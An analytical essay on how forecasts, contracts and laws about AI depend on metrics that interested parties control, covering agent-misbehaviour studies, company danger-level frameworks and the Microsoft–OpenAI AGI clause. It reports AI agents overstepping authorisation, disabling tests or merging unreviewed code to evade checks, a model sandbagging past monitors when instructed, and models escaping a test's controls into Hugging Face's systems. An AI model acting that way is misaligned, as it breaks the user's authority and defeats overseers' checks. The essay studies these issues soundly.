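# Resolving AI safety claims against metrics controlled by interested third parties

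## How a claim comes to depend on someone else's measurement

Forecasts, contracts and laws about artificial intelligence often depend on a figure or declaration that a third party publishes, such as a benchmark score, a ranking or a company's statement about its own model. *Resolution* means deciding whether a forecast came true, events triggered a contract term, or a company crossed a legal threshold. The *resolution source* is the publication, dataset or person whose output decides the matter. Problems arise when the source's publisher, or someone with influence over the publisher, stands to gain from one of the answers. Nine cases follow. Six come from AI and prediction markets, where money and legal duties already depend on such sources. The other three are older (music and book charts, credit ratings, and the interest-rate benchmark Libor) and are included because they have a long public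 record of failure and repair.

### One claim, several answers

It is harder than it sounds to check a claim such as "by the end of 2027, no leading AI model will take unauthorised actions in more than 1% of its sessions". Someone has to count the sessions in which an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools such as a file system or an email account, did not keep to its instructions. Two groups made such counts in 2026, and their figures ranged from zero to more than a quarter.

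*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 test tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped. Each task has an "authorization contract", A = (I, C, O), consisting of the user's instruction I, the criteria C for completing the task, and a list O of specific actions outside the assignment. A run counts as out of authorisation if the agent performs at least one action in O, regardless of whether harm followed or the task succeeded. Four models in 24 set-ups produced 6,864 runs, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% in the best set-up to 26.6% in the worst. The tasks deliberately put agents under some pressure to overstep, and the test environment leaves the forbidden actions technically possible, so the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

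The second count comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce that had an AI model judge some 8,600 sessions of coding agents doing real work. One of the two behaviours it looked for was "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for instance by switching off a test or merging code that nobody has reviewed. That is narrower than "unauthorised action" but close to what most people making the 1% claim would worry about. The study found monitor evasion in 14.7% of sessions from a public dataset and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own coding traffic, the rates were 0.7% and 0.0%.

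| What was counted | Runs or sessions | Rate | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, any action on the forbidden list | 6,864 | 19.2% | No |
| Public coding sessions, all monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | No |
| Public coding sessions, severe cases only | 4,990 | 1.9% | No |
| Transluce's own sessions, all monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | Yes |
| Transluce's own sessions, severe cases only | 3,671 | 0.0% | Yes |

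Other candidates include the Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) derived from 90,000 agent sessions. Arena is the model-ranking company formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

Once a source is named, someone still has to write the *resolution criteria*, the rule that turns the source's output into an answer. Suppose both sides of a bet agree to count severe cases in the public sessions. They still have to decide which model counts as "leading". Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 3,928 of those sessions, and its successor, Opus 4.7, for 48. One severe case in 48 sessions is a rate of 2.1%, so Opus 4.7 could pass only if it had none. The two sides also have to decide how much weight any one user can have. One user contributed 41 of the severe cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's projects contained explicit review rules for an agent to break. Excluding those 41 cases without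 changing the number of sessions lowers the rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. A rule that capped each user's weight would be reasonable, and it would bring the claim within a few cases of coming true.

The date needs to be defined just as carefully, because "by the end of 2027" could refer to when the agents did the work or to when somebody published the count, which may be months later.

### Who takes part

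A claim may come from a forecaster, a company making a commitment, or a legislator writing a threshold into a bill. An *interested party* is anyone whose money, reputation or legal freedom depends on how the claim is resolved. The *metric owner* is the organisation that produces the measurement and can change its method. The person who applies the criteria to the published figure may be a judge, the operator of a prediction market, or a friend holding the stakes of a bet.

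One organisation can hold several of these roles. An AI company that tests its own model and publishes the rate is both metric owner and interested party, and if it also rules on doubtful cases, the other side of the contract has very little left to rely on. The Transluce study shows a mild version of this overlap, since the lowest rates came from the organisation's own sessions. Nothing suggests that anyone skewed the count, and the rates may be low because many coding sessions have no review step for an agent to evade. Still, a contract that settled on those sessions would depend on the metric owner's own working habits.

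### How the answer goes wrong

The simplest failure is a false reading, where the published figure differs from what the method would have given if applied correctly. An AI judge might misread a transcript, or an employee might alter a cell in a spreadsheet. To guard against honest errors, Transluce had a second AI model argue against every verdict of "severe", and people then reviewed the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators check 35 of their tasks, and one judged all 35 well designed while the other judged 33 well designed. That is a respectable result for a research benchmark, but a measure with that much uncertainty is poorly suited to distinguishing 0.8% from 1.2%.

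A change in method can change how a claim resolves, even if every measurement is accurate. The metric's owner might adopt a better judge model or tighten a definition between the day of the bet and the day of resolution. Transluce revised its scoring rules over several rounds before publication, largely to remove false alarms among the severe cases. If it had made the same sensible revision halfway through a bet, the measured rate could have fallen without any agent behaving better.

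Selective measurement or publication is harder to see, because each published number may be true. A metric owner can leave out a model with embarrassing results, or run a test five times and report the best run. Selection can matter even when it is innocent. Transluce decided not to measure laziness because it was too difficult to prove from a transcript that an agent had neglected to do something, so its results would not reveal an agent that cut corners in that way.

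When the criteria are ambiguous, everyone accepts the figure but disagrees about what it settles. In one of the public sessions, an agent repeatedly merged code past the project's protections, and the user kept asking for more changes. The user may have minded but said nothing or, as Transluce suggests, may have found it convenient to skip the usual process. A rule that uses the word "unauthorised" without defining it doesn't settle whether these merges count.

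The last failure is that the source disappears. This seems the most likely of the five for the example claim, because both studies are single publications and neither group has promised a new count at the end of 2027. A *fallback* is the rule for what happens if the source is late, changed, wrong or gone. A *snapshot* is a dated, archived copy used for the resolution. It protects against later edits but doesn't help if the figure was never published.

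These failures can result from tampering, capture or honest error. *Tampering* is a one-off false change to a reading, by an insider or an outsider. *Capture* is an interested party's lasting influence over what a metric owner measures, how it measures, or what it publishes. Honest error needs no motive. Suppose the next Transluce-style count reported a severe rate of 0.9% when a careful recount would give 1.9%. A bribed employee might have deleted cases, which is tampering. The organisation might have come to depend on AI companies for income and gradually adopted a milder definition of "severe" without anyone lying, which is capture. Or the judge model might have been bad at reading Russian, which is honest error. An outsider would see 0.9% in all three situations. A recount under the published rules would expose the deleted cases and the misreadings, but it would reproduce the captured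 figure because those rules now include the milder definition.

### When manipulation pays

Deliberate interference is worth someone's while when the expected gain exceeds the cost plus the expected penalty:

$$G \times \Delta p > C + qF$$

Here G is what the interested party gains if the answer flips, Δp is how much the interference raises the probability of a flip, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty if caught.

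Suppose a source accepts session logs from volunteers, and a company has a contract that pays out if the published rate is 1% or lower. The company could send in thousands of short, dull sessions in which an agent has nothing to evade. In the Transluce figures, 1.9% of 4,990 sessions is about 95 severe cases, and adding some 4,500 clean sessions would lower the rate to 1%. To use invented numbers, suppose the extra sessions cost $100,000 to produce and raise the chance of a favourable answer from 30% to 70%, so that Δp is 0.4. If the company has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then pay $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, and the right-hand side comes to $200,000.

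If the contract is worth $200,000, the expected gain is 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000, which is less than the cost, so a company has no financial reason to interfere with the source. If the contract is worth $2 million, the expected gain is $800,000, four times the cost. The break-even point is $500,000. The source has the same staff, scoring rules and controls on what volunteers send in under both contracts, but it is less reliable under the larger one because more money depends on it. The metric's owner may not know this, since anyone can write a contract that cites a public number.

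The other terms matter as much as the stakes do. Δp depends heavily on how close the reading is to the threshold. Reclassifying a handful of cases can bring a rate of 1.1% under 1%, but no simple manipulation will do that for a rate of 19.2%. Selective publication often costs almost nothing and breaks no law, so C and F are both near zero and even a small gain makes it worthwhile. An interested party can also exploit honest errors by reporting only those that hurt its side. Each correction is legitimate, but the corrected figure is still biased in its favor.

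The economist Charles Goodhart was one of two social scientists who described the general pattern in the 1970s. Goodhart's law holds that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes"; Takeda and Ueda, in a paper on the velocity of money in Japan, cite page 116 of Goodhart's 1975 text for the wording. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart explains that central banks had seen the statistical relationships behind their money-supply targets break down, most dramatically for the measures they had chosen as targets. He made the remark at a conference in Sydney and meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line".

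Campbell's law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell's writing on the evaluation of government programmes. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His example was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Jobs and power had long depended on the votes, but nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

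Goodhart's and Campbell's laws overlap, but Goodhart's can apply even when nobody cheats. If AI developers trained their agents against a published list of forbidden actions, the measured rate would fall and might well stop reflecting how agents behave elsewhere, even if every figure were correct and every developer acted in good faith. Campbell's law covers that case and also the manipulation condition above, in which someone manipulates the reading itself.

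### What secrecy protects and what it hides

In the two 2026 studies, Zhang and colleagues released their tasks and code, and Transluce published its scoring rules in full and linked to the raw data, so anyone who doubts a verdict can check it. But a developer can also train a model on the 286 tasks until it passes them. Campbell described a similar problem in a Texarkana experiment, where a school paid outside contractors according to their pupils' test gains and the contractors taught the answers to particular test questions.

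An *opaque method*, one that outsiders cannot fully inspect or repeat, makes that much harder, because a developer who cannot see the questions must spend more (a higher C) for a smaller chance of moving the score (a lower Δp). But the same secrecy lowers q for everyone on the inside. If the metric owner lets one company see the questions early, allows it extra attempts, or scores its doubtful cases leniently, outsiders have nothing to check the result against. An outside evaluator discovered the coaching in Texarkana, but evaluators need some access to do that.

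Secrecy protects a metric from developers with no connection to its owner, but it also hides any special access the owner gives a favoured customer. The owner can partly solve this by publishing the list of people who have seen the test questions, since only the questions themselves have to stay hidden for the test to work.

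## Danger levels that AI companies assign to their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for the ability to cause severe harm and publish the category they assign, or *danger level*, such as OpenAI's "High" or one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Forecasters have estimated the probability that a model will be assigned a given level, the companies have made promises that depend on these levels, and some laws now require a company to follow its own written procedure. The company that assigns the level is an interested party, because a higher level can delay a product and force spending on safeguards.

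### From threshold to verdict

OpenAI assigns its levels under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the development of better models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels in each area. A model is High if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated Critical, and OpenAI published enough about the decision for readers to follow it step by step.

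According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. Neither condition contains a number, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "many" or "novel". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI models got past the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One could argue that this already met the second condition, or that the targets were not well defended enough or the method not novel enough. Under the framework, OpenAI makes that judgement.

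The company then chooses the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the document does not detail the evaluations, so OpenAI can wait until a model is ready before choosing them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. The replacement is probably the better test, but it is internal, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

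Results also depend on how the company runs the tests. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra reflect the access it gives to vetted cyber defenders, and an ordinary user would see weaker performance. That is the right choice for measuring danger, but anyone citing "Astra's score" has to specify the set-up. Every danger level also assumes that the model tried during testing, but a model may underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to sandbag, it could escape detection by the monitors. The card reports no case in which Astra hid its abilities unprompted.

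The company has the most freedom in interpreting results. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For Astra, the evidence included benchmark scores and sessions led by human experts. In those sessions, the model had taken over a hardened browser and run commands on the computer behind it, and it had combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. No rule makes any single result "Critical". OpenAI weighed the results together and concluded that Astra had reached that level.

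OpenAI reached that conclusion in stages. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that Astra "may" meet the threshold. By then it required its strictest security for any work on the model. It declared the threshold met on 1 September and published the system card, the document in which it reports test results, on 3 September. A contract on whether OpenAI would report a Critical model by 31 August would, read literally, resolve No, although the company had already been taking precautions for weeks on the assumption that the model might be Critical.

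The text can change even after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had logged corrections to a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured test, removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable. These changes look like improvements, and none affected the Critical finding. But a bet on one of the health scores could have resolved differently on 4 September and on 30 September unless both sides had agreed on which version to use.

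The Astra case is some evidence that self-interest doesn't always lead a company to find its own model safe. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. But a "Critical" rating also advertises how capable the model is, and OpenAI released it two days after the announcement. The company may benefit less from a low rating than from being able to declare its safeguards sufficient, which is also OpenAI's own judgement.

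The people who make these assessments can also change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records the company's reply that the team remains. Either way, someone relying on a future danger level has no say in who assigns it.

### What a rewrite does to an old claim

OpenAI's first framework had four risk areas (cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and four levels (low, medium, high and critical). The 2025 rewrite dropped the two lower levels and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics. It also removed persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive".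 He noted that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interest, which sounds like severe harm.

| Wording in the old claim | What the company changed | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports "Medium" | Abolished the level in April 2025 | Only a report of High or Critical can still make it true |
| OpenAI reports "High" on CBRN | Now tracks only the biological and chemical part | Somebody has to decide whether the new category counts |
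| OpenAI reports "High" on persuasion | Stopped tracking it in the framework | No report can settle it |
| Anthropic deploys only with the required safeguards | Replaced the policy in February 2026 | The promise survives only in an archived version |

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework again because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level in 2025, so a promise then to apply "the safeguards required at Critical" would have committed it to almost nothing. It had to settle many of those responses in the summer of 2026, when the first Critical model was already in development.

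Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed more deeply. Earlier versions made conditional promises. One was to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough from the danger thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the company had put the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in place. An outsider could in principle check whether Anthropic had kept that promise. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is organised around a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, and the safety levels have moved to an appendix. By 8 July the company had reached version 3.4.

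In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The research organisation GovAI took a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it doesn't help somebody who took a job or made an investment because of the old one. Parties to a contract can deal with this problem by attaching the version of the policy they rely on. A member of the public who believed a promise has no such document, and the company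 can lawfully replace the promise unless another agreement or law prevents it.

### Forecasts on OpenAI's levels

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast the year ahead. Alongside questions about benchmarks, it asked whether OpenAI would report higher danger levels by 31 December 2025. The levels in question were "pre-mitigation", meaning before the company adds safeguards. Because the questions turned on what OpenAI reported and not on how dangerous a model really was, anyone could look up the answer, but OpenAI would be supplying it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the survey, gives these results:

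| Risk area | Rise that would count | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | No answer, category removed |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI rewrote the framework less than three months after the survey closed. In May, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reviewed where the questions stood. The rewrite had not affected two of them, because OpenAI had already reported Medium for Deep Research on cybersecurity and for o3-mini on autonomy. The review gives different starting levels for cybersecurity and CBRN than Epoch AI's version does, but Epoch AI's must be right for cybersecurity, since a score already at Medium could not rise to Medium.

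The cybersecurity question was resolved partly by luck. If OpenAI had not reported Medium before April, only High or above would have counted. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, after the deadline, so the question would have resolved No or not at all, even though the models would have been just as capable.

The CBRN question was harder to resolve. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve it as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently and its newest models, o3 and o4-mini, had not reached High in the new biological and chemical category. At the end of the year, the question resolved Yes. Epoch AI applies the 2023 wording, under which a model was High if its help let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat, and says GPT-5.2 seems to have met that bar. Yes is probably the better answer, since serious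 help with biology alone would satisfy the old wording. But the question was about a score that OpenAI no longer issued, so whoever resolved it had to treat the new category as a substitute for the old one. If a large sum had been at stake, the losing side would have had grounds to dispute that substitution.

That choice could change a forecaster's record. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the answer is Yes, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If the answer is No, it scores 0.09. If the question is void, the forecast isn't scored, as happened with every forecast on persuasion.

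Forecasts were more accurate in the benchmark half of the survey. The median forecast was close to the result on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (1.1 against 1.13), and on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It was much too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI suspects that respondents overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report alarming results, and that this also contributed slightly to the low CBRN forecast. So allowing for the metric owner's interest made some forecasts worse in 2025. This doesn't show that the companies reported everything, because nobody outside them had an independent measurement to compare.

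The same CBRN question ran on the forecasting website Metaculus under the title *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*. It opened in December 2024, and the community forecast was 40% at one point, with nine forecasters, and 10% at another. After April 2025 such a forecast is hard to interpret, because someone at 10% might have doubted that models would help novices build weapons, or might have expected them to do so but doubted that this would count towards a Yes resolution. The parallel questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy both resolved Yes, with eight and six forecasters. Those numbers are too small to show much about forecasting skill, but the resolutions do show how the wording worked in practice.

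Other forecasts use both companies' categories. *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay that tracks progress using OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, predicts that AI will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons by late 2026 and novices by early 2028. It is now late 2026, and Anthropic has recently given its own assessment of whether AI can help develop novel weapons.

### Anthropic's recent findings and an outside review

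Anthropic sets a higher threshold for help with novel kinds of chemical and biological weapons than for help with known kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

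His doubt matters to anyone who wants to use such a verdict as a forecast. "Not crossed" describes one model on the day of the test and is weak evidence about the next model. People who signed a contract releasing a company from some duty for a year because of that verdict would be assuming that abilities rise gradually between tests.

The most informative outside check came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had stated in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the risk report.

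METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

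Both organisations would have given the same answer if asked only whether the risk was low. But if the risk is low because the models are limited, that answer may no longer hold for the next model, whereas good safeguards might hold for longer. Timing adds to the difficulty, because Anthropic had already published the system card for Opus 5.5 by the time METR's review of the July position appeared. Selective publication also affected the evidence for the verdict, though not the verdict itself, since a careful reader of the public report alone would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

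### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, and GovAI notes that the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws apply to the largest developers, defined partly by the computing power used in training.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. So the law binds the company to its current framework, not the version that somebody relied on two years earlier. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception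 would protect most honest mistakes in assigning a danger level, and it would be hard to prove that a company had deliberately skewed its judgement on a criterion as loose as "many hardened systems".

The state attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer under the law has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. F in the manipulation condition is therefore small compared with what a company might gain from releasing a major model a few months earlier, though bad publicity could cost it far more than the fine. New York's RAISE Act (2025) sets similar penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

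Companies may sign the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks to assess, and both appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company keeps for its legal duties. Harmful manipulation is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its *Preparedness Framework*. Anyone who writes a claim about "OpenAI's framework" now has to specify which document they mean.

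The powers to check a finding also differ. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessment, but does not require it to use any. California's attorney general can sue over a broken commitment, but no state inspector reruns the tests. The EU code calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, which brings it closer than any other body in these three regimes to being able to replace the company's finding with its own.

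### The case for letting companies test themselves

The companies can reply that nobody else has the access or the expertise. An unreleased model is among their most valuable secrets, and the tests may produce dangerous material. During its cybersecurity evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers before criminals could learn of them. Evaluators also have to work quickly, since only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the system card. The argument is even stronger for self-improvement, because OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its own researchers, and only OpenAI can watch them work.

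Some of this is convincing. A company's engineers know how to get the best performance out of a new model, and an outside tester who fails to do so will understate the danger. But the company controls access to the model and can grant it to outsiders. OpenAI announced in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. The research groups METR and Redwood Research produced their own reports after the Hugging Face incident, according to 日本時事新聞. Outsiders also sometimes have more expertise than the AI company. Government laboratories, for example, know far more about nuclear weapons than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

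The reply supports having the company run the tests much more than it supports letting the company alone decide what the results mean. An outside panel could have read the record of Astra's attack on the browser and judged whether the target was "hardened" without access to the model. The panel would still depend on the company for the full record, and METR's experience with the withheld examples shows how much the missing part can matter.

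A company can also pick outside reviewers it expects to be lenient. Since April 2026, under version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help govern the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes the reviewers somewhat more independent of the managers who want to release a model. But if the company pays the reviewers, the arrangement starts to resemble the issuer-pays model in credit ratings, where the party being rated pays the rating agency.

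## The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's ratings of its own models mostly affect when and how it releases them. But its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, licensed OpenAI's technology to Microsoft only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes people at most kinds of work. For almost seven years, a judgement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI could therefore have cancelled much of what Microsoft had paid for. The two companies twice changed how they would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in April 2026 they stopped making payments depend on it.

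| Version | Who decided | What a finding of AGI would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Put the new technology outside Microsoft's licence |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, subject to a profit test of about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | An expert panel, once OpenAI had declared AGI | Ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's access to research secrets and its exclusive rights |
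| April 2026 | Nobody | No effect on payments or on the licence |

In the first three versions, OpenAI stood to gain from a Yes and Microsoft from a No.

### The board's declaration

Microsoft invested $1 billion and computing power in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for access to its technology, and OpenAI insisted on the exception for AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition in OpenAI's charter is almost word for word the same.

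Anyone applying the definition would have to decide how to measure "most". If the measure is wages, office work counts heavily, and a model that only handles text and software might pass. If it is hours worked across the world, the same model would take much longer to pass, because farming, building and care would count for more. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's public definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That test is easier because it leaves out physical work and requires a model only to match humans.

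OpenAI's website was clearer about who would decide. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the site as saying, "The board determines when we've attained AGI". There was a reasonable case for giving the board this decision, since it belonged to a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and the exception was there to keep the most powerful systems from becoming one company's commercial property. But the board also governed the organisation that would get the rights back. Microsoft had no outside measurement to appeal to, and the definition was loose enough for a board to defend an early declaration in good faith.

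OpenAI's need for Microsoft's money and computers probably restrained it more than the definition did. A declaration would have damaged that relationship and very likely ended up in court. The possibility of a declaration could still help OpenAI bargain. Fortune reports that people saw the clause as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

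### A test measured in profit

The companies signed another agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on it by the news site The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under this agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most valuable work.

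This was an improvement for Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion. With the test set near $100 billion, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off while OpenAI's systems were still far from able to pay that return. OpenAI was losing money when the report came out and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so declaring AGI in the next few years would have been hard to defend.

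The test required the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, which can only be assessed with a forecast. An auditor could have checked past profits against the accounts, but only OpenAI had the detailed sales plans and cost estimates needed to make the forecast. OpenAI would have been both metric owner and interested party. A company raising money also has a reason to show investors optimistic projections, and the company could have used the same projections as evidence that it had passed the test.

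Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from advertising in a chatbot that falls well short of AGI, and the older definition would have had to rule that case out. Conversely, three companies might build AGI, by any ordinary meaning of the term, in the same year and compete prices down until none of them could make $100 billion. Their systems would then not count as AGI under the contract.

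### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies moved the final decision on AGI from OpenAI to an independent expert panel, which would verify any declaration that AGI had been reached (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). The agreement also made less depend on that decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even after AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

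A good deal of money still depended on the panel, because OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. If these payments came to $10 billion a year (an invented figure), each year's delay in verification would cost OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would receive that sum, but it also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, so as a shareholder it would bear roughly $2.7 billion of the cost. It would therefore gain about $7.3 billion from each year's delay. The shareholding brought the two companies' interests somewhat closer together, but they still had a large financial conflict over the panel's decision.

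OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose and pay the members, or what evidence they would use. The companies may have settled all of this in the contract, but outsiders could not tell what the panel was supposed to verify, or whether "independent" meant independent of OpenAI, of Microsoft or of both. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026). Someone forecasting whether the panel would verify AGI by 2028 would have had to guess whether the $100 billion test still applied.

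The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, which was what Microsoft had feared, but it could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. OpenAI usually had good reason to make one, but it also had at least one reason not to. A declaration would apparently have lifted the limits on computing power for any models Microsoft built by using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI.

The announcement is also inconsistent about when the parties' rights would change. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last "until Artificial General Intelligence", the computing limits until AGI was "declared", and the revenue share until the panel "verifies" it. If the panel had taken a year to reach its verdict, a reader of the announcement could not have told whether the exclusive rights ended at the start or the end of that year. The contract may be more precise, but the announcement would have led to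 a dispute if used as public resolution criteria.

### Fixed dates and a cap

The panel never had a declaration to judge. On 27 April 2026, two months after the joint statement, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Under it, OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause.

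According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break their existing contract. Doubts about the panel don't seem to have prompted it. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI models.

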